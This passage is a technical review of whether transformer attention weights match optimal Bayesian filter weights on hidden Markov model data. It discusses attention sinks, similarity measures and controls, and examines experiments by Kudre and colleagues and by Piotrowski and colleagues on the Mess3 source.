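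However, these weights depend only on the predictions, so they can't provide separate evidence about attention. A transformer that makes the same predictions as the filter on every sequence has the filter's weights in this sense, whatever its heads do. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that, on sequences of up to 20 observations from HMMs, the entropy of a small transformer's predictions differed from that of the exact filter's predictions by only 0.000075 bits on average. Even if the full distributions agree as closely as the entropies, many different attention patterns could produce them.

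### Signs, scale and later tokens

In the readout formula, all the weights have the same sign as rᵀṽ and sum to it. Optimal weights often have mixed signs. For the state that tends to change sign at each step, they alternate in sign and sum to only 0.44. The total is easy to match because value vectors can have any length. The signs are harder to match because a measurement needs a positive weight when it is the latest one and a negative weight one step later, but its position has the same value vector for every later query.

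A single head can't produce the alternating signs unless a later layer reverses them. Adding a second head with opposite value vectors can produce them, and Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in trained models. In the first layer, the residual path carries nothing from earlier tokens, so it can help only with the current one.

The scale can also change as observations accumulate. In the random-walk example with a known starting mean, the weights on the measurements sum to 0.5 after one measurement, 0.8 after two and 0.92 after three. The remaining weight is on the starting mean. A head could reproduce this with a start marker that stores the mean and receives 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.08 of the attention. Attention to the marker, which may seem uninformative, would then correspond to the filter's weight on the prior.

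In Piotrowski and colleagues' theory, the correction for the current token comes partly from its embedding, carried by the residual path, and partly from the position's attention to itself. This self-attention weight can therefore be whatever is left after the earlier positions, with the embedding supplying the rest of the correction.

The optimal weight on an observation depends only on the observations before it, whereas a softmax weight depends on the query and every key in the row, including the keys of later tokens. In the two-state example, the optimal weight on Z₁ is 0.110 whether Z₂ is 0 or 1. An attention head's weight on Z₁ would change with Z₂ if the keys for Z₂ = 0 and Z₂ = 1 had different scores. Two algorithms can divide the same estimate differently among the observations, so their individual weights can differ even when their totals match.

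### Attention sinks

A softmax head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. As a result, certain positions, most often the first, accumulate attention from many queries regardless of what their tokens mean. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes these positions, which are called attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures the share of attention on the first position. In a context of 160 tokens, a share of 0.5 is eighty times what the position would receive under an even split.

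If the sink's value vector is short, attending to it is close to doing nothing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality: the output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the value lengths. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) derives how much attention the sink then needs. Suppose all other value vectors have a component of at least c₁ in some common direction, and the sink's value vector has length at most c₀. To keep the output shorter than δ, the sink must receive an attention weight of at least

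$$\frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}.$$

With c₁ = 1, c₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.86. The bound holds only if the value vectors point in a common direction, because otherwise they could cancel without a sink.

An experiment in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) supports the view that the sum-to-one constraint causes sinks. In an ordinary language model with 124 million parameters, the first position received 6.0% of the attention, and its value vectors were 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. In a second version, whose softmax had an extra entry that belonged to no token, the first position received only 0.5%, its value vectors were 0.99 times as long, and the spare attention moved to the extra entry.

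Each row of attention weights can be compared with filter weights after deleting the sink and rescaling the rest, but this assumes that the sink contributes nothing to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tests this assumption in models that process images and text. In models with full attention, the sinks took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3–16% of the output's length, and removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. But in the layers of Gemma-4 that can attend only to a limited window, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and supplied most of the output.

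Short value vectors can matter too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B tend to point against those of other tokens. When they shrank these vectors toward zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They attribute this to the first token's role as an attention sink, which they say cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens.

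Rescaling a row also discards information about scale. In the made-up head, deleting the marker and rescaling the row would turn 0.2 and 0.3 into 0.4 and 0.6, which doubles both effective weights. There is no need to delete a sink with a value of zero when comparing effective weights, because its effective weight is already zero.

### Measuring the agreement

Kudre and colleagues compare side-by-side heatmaps of attention and control weights by eye. A heatmap quickly shows whether weight follows particular tokens or lags, but it is a poor guide to the size of the weights. In their figures, the colour scale runs from 0 to 1 for attention and from −1 to 1 for control weights, so even weights that matched perfectly in absolute value would appear in different colours. A bigger problem is that when only a few tokens in a source are informative, any good predictor has to use them, so quite different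 algorithms could produce similar-looking heatmaps.

Almost any two decreasing sequences correlate strongly, so a high correlation doesn't show that attention weights match the optimal filter weights. The optimal weights for the random walk begin 0.618, 0.236, 0.090 and 0.034. Over these four lags, the straight-line weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an ordinary correlation of 0.93 with the optimal weights and a rank correlation of 1. But they give an expected squared error of 0.76, 23% above the minimum of 0.618. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, also leaves the correlation unchanged but changes the estimate.

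*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a stricter measure, intersection over union, which is the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position divided by the sum of the larger ones. It is 0.61 for the random-walk weights and the straight line. The measure requires non-negative weights, so negative filter weights would have to be replaced by their absolute values or compared separately.

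Another option is to fit a decay rate to the weights as a function of lag, but one rate can't describe weights that depend on the tokens. Averaging over sequences makes this worse, because the average can decline smoothly even when no single row does. If value vectors differ in length between positions, the attention weights also decay differently from the effective weights.

Piotrowski and colleagues derive a sharper test. For their family of three-state sources, the theory of constrained belief updates predicts

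$$\alpha_{t+m,s}=\zeta^{m}\alpha_{t,s}\qquad (t>s),$$

where ζ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. With ζ = 0.55, a token that gets a weight of 0.40 from one position should get 0.22 from the next and 0.12 from the one after. Both sides refer to the same token, so its value vector cancels and the raw attention weights are enough. The test still leaves out the length and direction of the value vectors, which need predictions of their own.

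Researchers can also compare a learned parameter with its theoretical value. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* does this for the output map W of its small transformer, whose theoretical value is the product W_th R. Here R is the linear readout of recent tokens from the internal vector x, and W_th is the best linear map from those tokens to the prediction. The difference between W and W_th R shrank as the window of recent tokens grew, and levelled off at about six tokens.

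The match between W_th R and W is less independent evidence than it looks, because R comes from a regression that predicts the recent tokens, z, from the internal vector, x. The best linear prediction of W_th z from x is therefore W_th R x. If Wx already agrees closely with the window predictor's output, W_th z, then W_th R has to be close to W, at least in directions where x varies much. The result shows that a linear readout of x behaves like a window predictor, but not which attention weights produced x.

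### Controls

Training the same network from several random starts shows whether a match is typical. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their translation model five times and extracted word alignments from the head with the largest average norm. Four runs had error rates between 23.6% and 25.7%, and the fifth had 77.5%, so a single run could have given either result. Training time also matters. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) attributes some remaining variation in learned attention patterns to limited training, because the parameters may keep changing after the test loss appears to settle.

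Comparing an untrained network's attention weights with the filter weights shows how much of the resemblance comes from the architecture. The untrained network's attention scores are usually small, so position t gives each visible token a weight of about 1/t. The weight on any one token therefore falls as the sequence continues, even before any training. Hayes and colleagues include uniform attention among the baselines for their similarity scores, which serves much the same purpose.

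To test whether a head's weights respond to the data, the experimenter can compare them with a position-only control, made by averaging the head's attention over many sequences. The experimenter checks whether this average resembles the optimal weights as closely as the individual attention rows do, or predicts as well. The control should do well for an HMM that forgets its past quickly, because the optimal weights hardly vary between sequences. On a source with longer memory, a head whose weights only decay with lag should do worse than one that adapts to the observations.

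A test can distinguish two algorithms only on data where their predictions differ. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trains small transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. A model could predict from the overall frequency of each token or from what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The test data include sources in which all tokens are equally common in the long run, so predicting from overall frequencies is no better than guessing uniformly. Without such tests, several algorithms may fit the model's behavior. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* compared 12 pre-trained language models with a set of known predictors on 75 HMM configurations, and no single predictor matched the models everywhere.

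The decay of the weights can be used as a similar test for filtering. Piotrowski and colleagues' ratio ζ depends only on the transition matrix, whereas a filter's weights also depend on how noisy the observations are. In the random-walk example, raising the measurement variance from 1 to 4 changed the ratio between successive weights from 0.38 to 0.61. Training transformers on sources that share a transition matrix but have different emission probabilities could therefore distinguish between the two explanations.

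### Replacing the learned pattern

To test whether an attention pattern affects the network's performance, researchers can replace a head's attention weights with a simpler pattern, keep its value vectors and measure the loss. Similarity to filter weights doesn't show whether the pattern has this effect. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) used this approach on pre-trained models, replacing input-dependent attention with constant matrices. If a model relies heavily on input-dependent attention, its performance should fall sharply after the replacement.

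In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention in some heads of a language model with averages that depend only on position. The model had 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and they chose the heads whose attention varied least between inputs. Replacing a quarter of the heads halfway through training, then training further, raised perplexity by 0.77%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by about 0.008.) Replacing a quarter at the end of training, without training further, raised perplexity by 8.2%, or the loss by about 0.08. The fixed patterns therefore did less harm in the first case in large part because the other parameters adjusted to them.

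Li and colleagues found that replacing half the heads midway through training raised perplexity by 2.5%. In their controls, removing the same heads entirely raised it by 3.0%, and applying average patterns to randomly chosen heads raised it by 3.6%. Random position-only patterns did worse than averages, but the differences were small when at most a quarter of the heads were affected. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the inserted pattern was right when training continues after the replacement.

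Hayes and colleagues had a language model write short programs that compute a head's attention from the text, then put the programs' output into GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B without retraining. With a quarter of the heads replaced, average perplexity rose by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong kind, such as a syntactic rule in a head that follows position, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% when only 5–10% of the heads were replaced. Setting the heads' output to zero was a much tougher control. In TinyLlama, the programs did only as well as zeros until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect that many of the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks that the model could do without.

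None of these three studies inserted filter weights into a transformer, and an experiment that does so seems to be missing from the literature. It couldn't simply overwrite the attention weights, because filter weights may be negative, which softmax attention weights can't be, and because the trained value vectors are adjusted to the learned attention weights. A head that computes exactly the right sum could fail if it were given the filter weights but kept its old value vectors. The experimenter would have to replace the products of attention weights and value vectors, writing each observation's optimal contribution into the direction that carries the prediction.

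The loss after such a replacement would need to be compared with the loss after inserting zeros, uniform attention or the average learned pattern instead. The loss would also be an insensitive measure on a mostly predictable source, because wrong weights on predictable tokens reduce accuracy only slightly. It could therefore stay unchanged even if the learned and optimal weights differed greatly.

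## Do the two sets of weights match in a small trained transformer?

In May 2026, Kudre and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on binary data from a known HMM and plotted its attention weights beside the control weights for the same sequence. Both plots have stripes at the same few tokens, but the weights differ in sign and size. Slightly changing the HMM's transition probabilities changes the control weights but not the attention weights.

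### A source with two cycles

The source generates a sequence by repeatedly adding one of two patterns. The long pattern is two 1s followed by fourteen 0s, and the short pattern is one 1 followed by four 0s. When a pattern ends, a fair coin flip determines which one comes next.

An HMM with 16 hidden states produces this data. State 16 emits the 1 that opens every pattern. The next state is equally likely to be state 1, which emits the second 1 of a long pattern, or state 12, which emits the first 0 of a short one. A long pattern continues from state 1 through states 2 to 11 and then reaches state 12. States 12 to 15 emit the last four 0s of either pattern.

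The coin is the only source of randomness, and the second token of each pattern reveals the result. A predictor that knows its position in the cycle is therefore uncertain about one token per pattern, and that token costs it ln 2. Since the average pattern has (16 + 5)/2 = 10.5 tokens, the lowest possible loss is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{10.5}\approx 0.066$$

nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A predictor that starts at a random point must first find its position. This adds 2.71 nats in total and raises the minimum average over the first 64 tokens to about 0.107.

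One token in seven is a 1, and a predictor that always assigns 1 a probability of 1/7 has a loss of 0.410, much higher than the minimum. A loss close to the minimum is therefore good evidence that a model keeps track of its position.

The transformer was a nanoGPT with one layer, one attention head and an embedding dimension of 16, and the sequences had 64 tokens. After 40,000 training iterations its loss was close to that of the exact filter.

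### Why the control weights are sparse

For binary data, the control weight is the covariance of the token's code with the part of the answer still to be estimated, divided by the code's variance. If the token is certain, the covariance and variance are both zero, and Chang and Mehta's algorithm sets the weight to zero. Once the position is known, only the second token of each pattern is uncertain, so only that token has a non-zero weight.

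The sequence that Kudre and colleagues display has patterns starting at positions 2, 7, 23, 39, 44 and 49. They show the weights for a query at position 54 separately. Suppose the target is the probability that token 55 is a 1. The weights then follow from the forecasts. Just after the opening 1 at position 39, for example, this probability is 0.563. If the pattern turns out to be long, token 55 opens the next pattern and is certainly a 1. If it turns out to be short, the probability drops to 0.125. Half the difference is 0.438, the weight on token 40. The same calculation for the last four patterns gives:

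| Pattern starts at | Second token | Code | Weight on it | Forecast for token 55 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (long) | 1 | +1 | 0.188 | 0.563 |
| 39 (short) | 0 | −1 | 0.438 | 0.125 |
| 44 (short) | 0 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.250 |
| 49 (long) | 1 | +1 | −0.250 | 0 |

The forecast before the first of these rows is 0.375, and each row adds its weight times its code. The last pattern alone determines the prediction, because a long pattern that starts at 49 must have a 0 at position 55. Yet the largest weight is on a token from two patterns earlier. A control weight measures how much a token changed the forecast when it arrived, and later tokens may have made that change irrelevant.

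The weights also depend strongly on the query. The weight on token 40 is −0.125 when predicting token 54, 0.438 for token 55 and 0.250 for token 56. A single head can't produce such sign changes, so the MLP after it would have to transform the same value vector differently at different positions.

### What the heatmaps share

In the heatmaps, each row is a query and each column a position in the sequence. Both are mostly blank, with vertical stripes at the 1s, where many later queries give weight to the same position. Kudre and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern "qualitatively resembles" the control weights, and that the transformer learned this pattern without being given the HMM.

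The paper reports losses but no similarity score for the weights, so it can claim only that they match "qualitatively". The two sets differ in their signs and totals, and the comparison leaves out the value vectors, so it doesn't show what the head contributes at each stripe.

The stripes also don't line up quite as well as they appear to. The attention weight at position 39 multiplies the value vector at position 39, but the control chosen at time t multiplies the token at t + 1. Kudre and colleagues say the control stripes lie where the token is a 1, which is possible only if the plot puts each control at the time it is chosen. The control stripe at position 39 is therefore the weight on token 40, which is a 0. If every control were plotted at the token it multiplies, the stripes would fall on 0s in all the short patterns.

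The control weights are also not the only optimal ones, because many token sequences can't occur in this source. For example, the token five steps after a pattern's opening 1 is always the opposite of the pattern's second token. After a short pattern it is the next opening 1, and in a long pattern it is a 0. Adding the same number to the weights on these two tokens therefore changes no prediction. In the table, subtracting 0.438 from the weights on tokens 40 and 44 changes them to 0 and −0.438, which moves the stripe but leaves the prediction just as accurate. The sparse pattern in the heatmap therefore depends on the rule that certain tokens get a weight of zero.

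Kudre and colleagues repeated the comparison with a long pattern of 128 tokens, sequences of 256 tokens and an embedding dimension of 128. The attention was again on the 1s. The control weights were too, but they also had a periodic pattern, reflecting the long cycle, that the attention weights lacked. The loss is a less sensitive test here because the long-run minimum is 0.010 and always announcing the frequency of 1s gives 0.108, which are close together on their plot's scale of 0 to 1.

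### Would counting give the same stripes?

A simple counting rule predicts this source perfectly once the position is known:

- After a 1 that follows a 0, the probability of another 1 is 0.5.
- After a single 1 and four 0s, the next token is a 1.
- After fourteen 0s, the next token is a 1.
- In all other cases, the next token is a 0.

The rule never needs more than the last fourteen tokens, and it contains no transition matrix and no distribution over 16 hidden states.

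One attention layer could implement such a rule. The nanoGPT models of Chen and colleagues use learned position vectors. If the model in the two-cycle experiment does too, the value vector of a 1 at position 49 can carry the number 49, and the residual path at position 54 can carry the number 54. The MLP can then use the difference. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a hand-built transformer with a similar mechanism, in which later tokens attend to a marker token and retrieve its position. A model that did this with the 1s would have vertical stripes in its attention heatmap.

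On clean data, counting and filtering give the same probabilities, because the number of 0s since the last 1, together with whether that 1 was single or double, identifies the hidden state. The two methods could still reach those probabilities differently, but the stripes are consistent with both. Kudre and colleagues designed the source so that the 1s would carry all the predictive information, and wanted to know whether attention would focus on them. The heatmap is enough to settle that question, but it is much weaker evidence that the transformer's algorithm resembles the dual filter.

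Attention falls on different tokens when the information is in different tokens. The small transformer that *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* describes as a window predictor also had one layer and one head, but it concentrated its attention on a few recent tokens. A window of fourteen tokens would be enough for the two-cycle source as well.

Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, develop this explanation mathematically. They consider HMMs whose hidden state depends on its last N values and whose filter forgets a wrong starting belief. If a predictor sees only the last M observations, its error is at most proportional to

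$$\alpha^{\lfloor M/N\rfloor},$$

where α is below 1 when the filter forgets quickly enough. They also construct a transformer with M + 1 layers and one head per layer that carries out this truncated filter. On their account, near-optimal loss requires that a finite window be nearly sufficient and that the transformer be able to learn the map from window to prediction. It doesn't require attention weights to equal control weights.

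Noisy data could distinguish the filter from the simplest counting rule, which counts from the latest 1. If one token in ten is flipped, about 40% of the 1s in this source are false, so that rule would often start from the wrong place. The filter would compare the latest 1 with earlier ones. Kudre and colleagues trained models on data with this much noise, and the models' losses stayed near the optimum. This is some evidence against a rule that relies on the latest 1 alone, but judging its strength would require the loss of the best such rule on the same data. A rule that combined counts from several 1s would be harder to exclude.

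### Fewer dimensions than hidden states

Kudre and colleagues also varied the size of both models from 2 to 64, where size is the embedding dimension for nanoGPT and the number of hidden states in an HMM for the dual filter. They estimated the HMM's transition and emission probabilities from the same data with the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method that alternates between inferring the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities.

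With 16 or more, both models came close to the minimum loss. With 8, the dual filter did clearly worse, but nanoGPT remained near the minimum, and its attention stayed on the 1s. Kudre and colleagues call this the "non-Markovian advantage". They interpret it as the transformer implicitly using dependence on the more distant past that a small Markov model can't represent.

The difference is real, but an 8-state HMM has less memory than a transformer with an 8-dimensional embedding. The HMM filter stores everything it remembers in a belief state with seven free numbers. The transformer keeps 8 numbers for each of up to 64 positions, or up to 512 in all, and can use any of them at every step. The embedding dimension limits how much it stores about each token but doesn't limit how far back it can attend.

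Eight hidden states are too few. Six of them can represent the two kinds of 1 and the last four 0s exactly, which leaves two for the ten 0s in between. If the HMM stays in each of these two for five steps on average, the stretch has the right average length, but the HMM can't predict when it will end. Its loss is 0.20, three times the minimum. Other 8-state HMMs may do somewhat better, but none can count to fourteen exactly and also keep the short pattern separate.

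The models also differ in their number of parameters. An 8-state HMM with two tokens has 71 free parameters. A one-layer nanoGPT with an embedding dimension of 8 has about 1,320, if it has the same parts as the models of Chen and colleagues. An HMM with that many parameters would have about 36 hidden states, more than twice as many as this source needs. In the sweep, the 32-state HMM was already near the optimum with 1,055 parameters, so the sweep shows no advantage for the transformer at equal parameter counts.

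Kudre and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the term. Chen and colleagues set the two dimensions equal because the number of parameters grows with the square of the dimension in both kinds of model, but the constants differ. For a source with 64 hidden states and 128 tokens, their HMM-based network had 12,352 parameters and their one-layer nanoGPT had 73,920. The loss was 1.569 for the HMM-based network and 1.458 for nanoGPT, with a minimum of 1.368. When they reduced nanoGPT's embedding dimension to 16, it had 9,264 parameters and performed about as well as the HMM-based network.

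Their results also show that Baum–Welch can give poor estimates even with the correct number of hidden states. On the same source, its loss fell only to 1.951, although the HMM-based network could represent the same set of models. In the two-cycle experiment, Baum–Welch worked well with 16 or more states. With 8 states, some of the dual filter's extra loss may come from poor Baum–Welch estimates rather than the limit on the number of states.

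"Non-Markovian" is also a confusing name for the advantage. The source's hidden state is Markovian, and a 16-state HMM predicts the source as well as any model can. The observed tokens are not Markovian, because the latest token is not enough to predict the next, but that is true of data from most HMMs. Kudre and colleagues call the dual filter's failure at 8 states a capacity issue. The sweep shows that a transformer can use a longer memory than its embedding dimension suggests, but not that it has found structure a sufficiently large HMM would miss.

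### Small changes to the source

In another experiment, Kudre and colleagues mixed either the transition or the emission probabilities with a uniform distribution:

$$A_\varepsilon(x,x')=(1-\varepsilon)A(x,x')+\frac{\varepsilon}{16},\qquad C_\varepsilon(x,z)=(1-\varepsilon)C(x,z)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The results cover ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, with a separately trained nanoGPT for each. In the first kind of perturbation, the hidden state occasionally jumps to a random place in the cycle. In the second, it still follows the cycle, but a fraction ε/2 of the tokens is wrong.

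| | Control weights | Attention weights | nanoGPT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Vertical stripes at the 1s | Vertical stripes at the 1s | Near-optimal |
| Changed transitions | Diagonal stripes | Vertical stripes at the 1s | Near-optimal |
| Changed emissions | At the 1s, more diffuse as ε grows | At the 1s, more diffuse as ε grows | Near-optimal |

A diagonal stripe means that the weight depends on the lag, so each query gives weight to tokens the same number of steps back. The control weights became diagonal even at ε = 0.01.

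This experiment is a better test than the original because the optimal weights are now unique. With changed emissions, every hidden state can emit both tokens, which is the sufficient condition that Chang and Mehta give. With changed transitions, each state still emits only one token, but the hidden state can jump to a state that emits the other, so both tokens are possible after every history, provided the starting probabilities also allow both. The mismatch in the second row therefore can't come from an arbitrary choice among equally good control weights.

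The definition of the weights helps explain the sudden change at ε = 0.01. Suppose a query is in the middle of a long pattern, where the original source allows only a 0. With changed transitions, a 1 is possible but rare, and it can appear only if the hidden state has jumped. The probability that the next token is also a 1 then rises from almost 0 to between 0.25 and 0.5. The weight on the latest token is half this difference, so it is between 0.125 and 0.25 no matter how small ε is, as long as ε is above 0. The covariance and variance that define the weight both shrink toward zero with ε, but their ratio doesn't. At ε = 0, a 1 cannot appear, and the algorithm sets the weight to zero.

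Changed emissions have a different effect. The hidden state can't jump, so a 1 in the middle of a long pattern is almost certainly an error. Such a 1 hardly changes the belief state, and its weight stays close to zero. This fits the finding that the control weights remained on the 1s.

Ignoring surprises that almost never happen makes a transformer's predictions only slightly worse. By the earlier formula, the error added by a wrong weight is proportional to the variance of the token's code. At ε = 0.01, the unexpected 1 has a probability of about 0.01 or less, so replacing its weight of at most 0.25 with zero adds at most about 0.0025 to the expected squared error. The control weights can therefore change from vertical to diagonal while the best predictions on typical sequences barely change. The attention weights stayed vertical, as one would expect from a model trained only to predict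 well.

This explanation is less convincing at ε = 0.2, where jumps are common, but good weights can also reduce the loss less there. A predictor given the exact hidden state behind the latest token would still have a loss of 0.185, and one that always predicted the frequency of 1s would have a loss of 0.359. The filter's loss lies between these values. This range is about half as wide as for the original source, so a given difference in loss matters more, and it is harder to judge from a plot whether a model is "near-optimal".

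Kudre and colleagues suggest that the diagonal pattern arises because the filter combines evidence from several past cycles instead of relying on one branching point. That seems plausible for ε = 0.01, where the hidden state has a 53% chance of going 64 steps without a random jump. At ε = 0.2, the chance of going 16 steps without one is only 3%, so tokens from several cycles back contain almost no information. If the attention stripes still extend that far, much of the attention must go to tokens that can barely improve the prediction. The value vectors or the MLP may cancel the effect of these tokens, but the attention heatmap can't show this.

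They warn against over-interpreting the structure of the weights because "performance and weight pattern are distinct", and they leave open whether sparse attention explains nanoGPT's good performance. The results with changed transitions support this warning, since they show that a transformer can predict almost as well as the optimal filter with attention weights that look quite different from the unique control weights. It is still unknown whether its effective weights also differ.

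### A source with 384 hidden states

The two-cycle source is unusually easy to learn. Chang and Mehta had earlier trained a larger nanoGPT, with six layers, six heads and an embedding dimension of 384, on HMMs with 384 hidden states and 66 tokens. The hidden state moved around a fixed cycle, and each state had its own randomly generated emission probabilities. To predict well, the model had to infer the current position in the cycle from noisy tokens and then produce the right distribution for that position.

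Chang and Mehta measured the error as the largest difference, over all tokens, between nanoGPT's probability and the exact filter's. For one emission matrix, this error fell layer by layer, from near 1 to between 0.1 and 0.0001 after the last layer. For another, it stayed high in every layer and the final predictions were poor. They suggest that the transformer succeeds when few tokens are likely because the prediction task is then in some sense simple, but they say they have no theory to make this precise.

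A transformer of this size may still be able to represent the filter, despite this failure. The model had more than 10 million parameters, while a table of all the emission probabilities has about 25,000 entries. The problem may have been the training. Chang and Mehta report careful tuning, but their learning-rate schedule covered only 2,000 steps, compared with 40,000 iterations in the two-cycle experiment. They didn't report whether longer training would have helped.

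Results from *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* also suggest that the training setup matters. The transformer that closely matched the exact filter's entropy had 2.68 million parameters and was tuned for the task. Another transformer of about the same size, which the paper used to compare architectures, had an average entropy error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the tuned model's error. The tuned model also stayed close to the exact answer on sequences up to 2.5 times as long as its training sequences.

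In the 384-state experiment, Chang and Mehta compared predictions, not weights. Comparing nanoGPT's attention weights with the control weights for the emission matrix on which it succeeded would be a much harder test than the same comparison on the two-cycle source. With that matrix, each token gives only partial information about the position, so the experimenter couldn't predict from the sequence alone where the stripes should be.

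## What does attention match when the data come from other hidden-state models?

In the two-cycle experiment, the attention weights resembled the exact filter's weights only loosely. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how the filter would have to change for one attention layer to compute it, and derived an attention pattern from the changed filter. On a noisy three-state HMM called Mess3, their trained transformers had nearly that pattern.

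### Mess3 and its belief states

Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, both numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays in the same state. The resulting state then emits the token with the same number with probability a (α in the paper) and each of the other tokens with probability (1 − a)/2. In the long run all three states are equally common, so the belief state before any data is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

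The main example has x = 0.15 and a = 0.6. A single 0 changes the belief state to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Because its three probabilities sum to one, a belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief states for all possible token sequences gives a fractal, an example of what Shai and colleagues call belief-state geometry.

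They used linear regression to find this fractal in the last layer of a trained transformer, and ran controls to check that the regression hadn't created it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data recovered the fractal in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

The fractal shows what the transformer has computed by its last layer, but not how. Piotrowski and colleagues found a second fractal, with a different shape, between the attention layer and the MLP, and their theory explains that shape.

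### A sum in place of a product

Let T⁽ᶻ⁾ be the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token z. The exact filter multiplies one such matrix per token and rescales:

$$b_t=\frac{\pi\,T^{(z_1)}T^{(z_2)}\cdots T^{(z_t)}}{\pi\,T^{(z_1)}T^{(z_2)}\cdots T^{(z_t)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where π is the row of long-run state probabilities and **1** is a column of ones.

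An attention head can only add up contributions from separate positions. Simplex (2025), the research group of Riechers and Shai, describes the approach as taking the recurrent equations for belief updating and constraining them to the form that attention allows. The result is the constrained belief update:

$$r_t=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(p_{z_s}A^{t-s}-\pi\right).$$

Here p_z is the belief state after seeing token z and nothing else, and multiplying by the transition matrix A moves it forward one step. Each past token contributes the correction it would make if it were the only token observed. (The paper's main text computes p_z with a shortcut that is not exact for Mess3. In this example it makes every correction about 0.71 times as long, without changing its direction or its decay. The appendix has the exact form.)

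The two updates agree on a single token and then diverge:

| Tokens, oldest first | Exact belief state | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.441, 0.412, 0.147 | 0.464, 0.472, 0.064 |
| A long run of 0s | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

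After 1, 1, 1, 0, the exact filter and the constrained update even disagree about which state is most likely. Three 1s in a row partly repeat the same evidence. The exact filter discounts the repetition, while the constrained update adds all three corrections in full. This overcounting gets worse when tokens are more reliable. With a = 0.9, the constrained update would give state 0 a "probability" of 1.59 after a long run of 0s.

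### The predicted attention pattern

In Mess3, one transition changes the probability p of a state to

$$(1-2x)\,p+x\,(1-p)=(1-3x)\,p+x.$$

Subtracting 1/3 from both sides shows that the difference from 1/3 shrinks by the factor ζ = 1 − 3x. The constrained update is therefore

$$r_t=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\zeta^{\,t-s}\left(p_{z_s}-\pi\right).$$

With x = 0.15, a token's correction has 0.55 of its original size after one step, 0.303 after two and 0.166 after three.

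The number ζ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Other HMMs can have several eigenvalues besides 1, and Piotrowski and colleagues give the general spectral form for any diagonalizable A:

$$r_t=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sum_{\lambda\neq 1}\lambda^{t-s}\,p_{z_s}P_\lambda,$$

where the matrix P_λ extracts the part of a correction that shrinks by λ per step.

To connect this to a transformer, they assume that some linear map f takes the residual stream to the plane of the triangle. A head adds α_{t,s}v_s for position s, so for every earlier token

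$$\alpha_{t,s}\,f(v_s)=\zeta^{\,t-s}\left(p_{z_s}-\pi\right),\qquad s<t.$$

The value vector v_s is the same for every later query, so all of the decay must come from the attention weight. Value vectors for the same token must also be parallel, since the right side of the equation always points toward that token's corner of the triangle. The equation constrains only the effective weight.

The sum-to-one rule can explain why the first position got unusually high attention in the trained models. If every position from the second onward gives itself the same weight u, the remaining 1 − u at position 2 goes entirely to position 1. At position 3, the weight on position 1 falls to ζ(1 − u), which leaves (1 − ζ)(1 − u) for position 2. Each later position gets the same weight as position 2 did from the position after it. With ζ = 0.55, the first position therefore gets 2.2 times as much attention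 as others at the same lag. For the first token to have no more influence than the others, its value vector has to be 0.45 times as long as theirs.

### What the trained models did

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each pair of values of a and x. Each model had an embedding dimension of 64 and an MLP with 256 hidden units, and they trained it on about 15 million tokens. They then recorded the internal vectors for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens, including the 59,049 sequences of exactly ten.

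At x = 0.15 and a = 0.6, the attention weights depended almost entirely on lag, and each additional step of lag multiplied them by about 0.55. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle, and the token embeddings lay near its centre. The weighted sum of the value vectors produced the intermediate fractal.

The evidence for this match is also a set of plots without a similarity score, but this is a more demanding test than the two-cycle heatmaps because the theory predicts a number, the decay factor, from the HMM alone. The same equations predict the directions and relative lengths of the value vectors.

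The theory doesn't account for everything in the vector after attention. A constrained belief for three states has only two free numbers, and the best two dimensions captured 89% of the variance in this vector, so at least 11% must come from something else.

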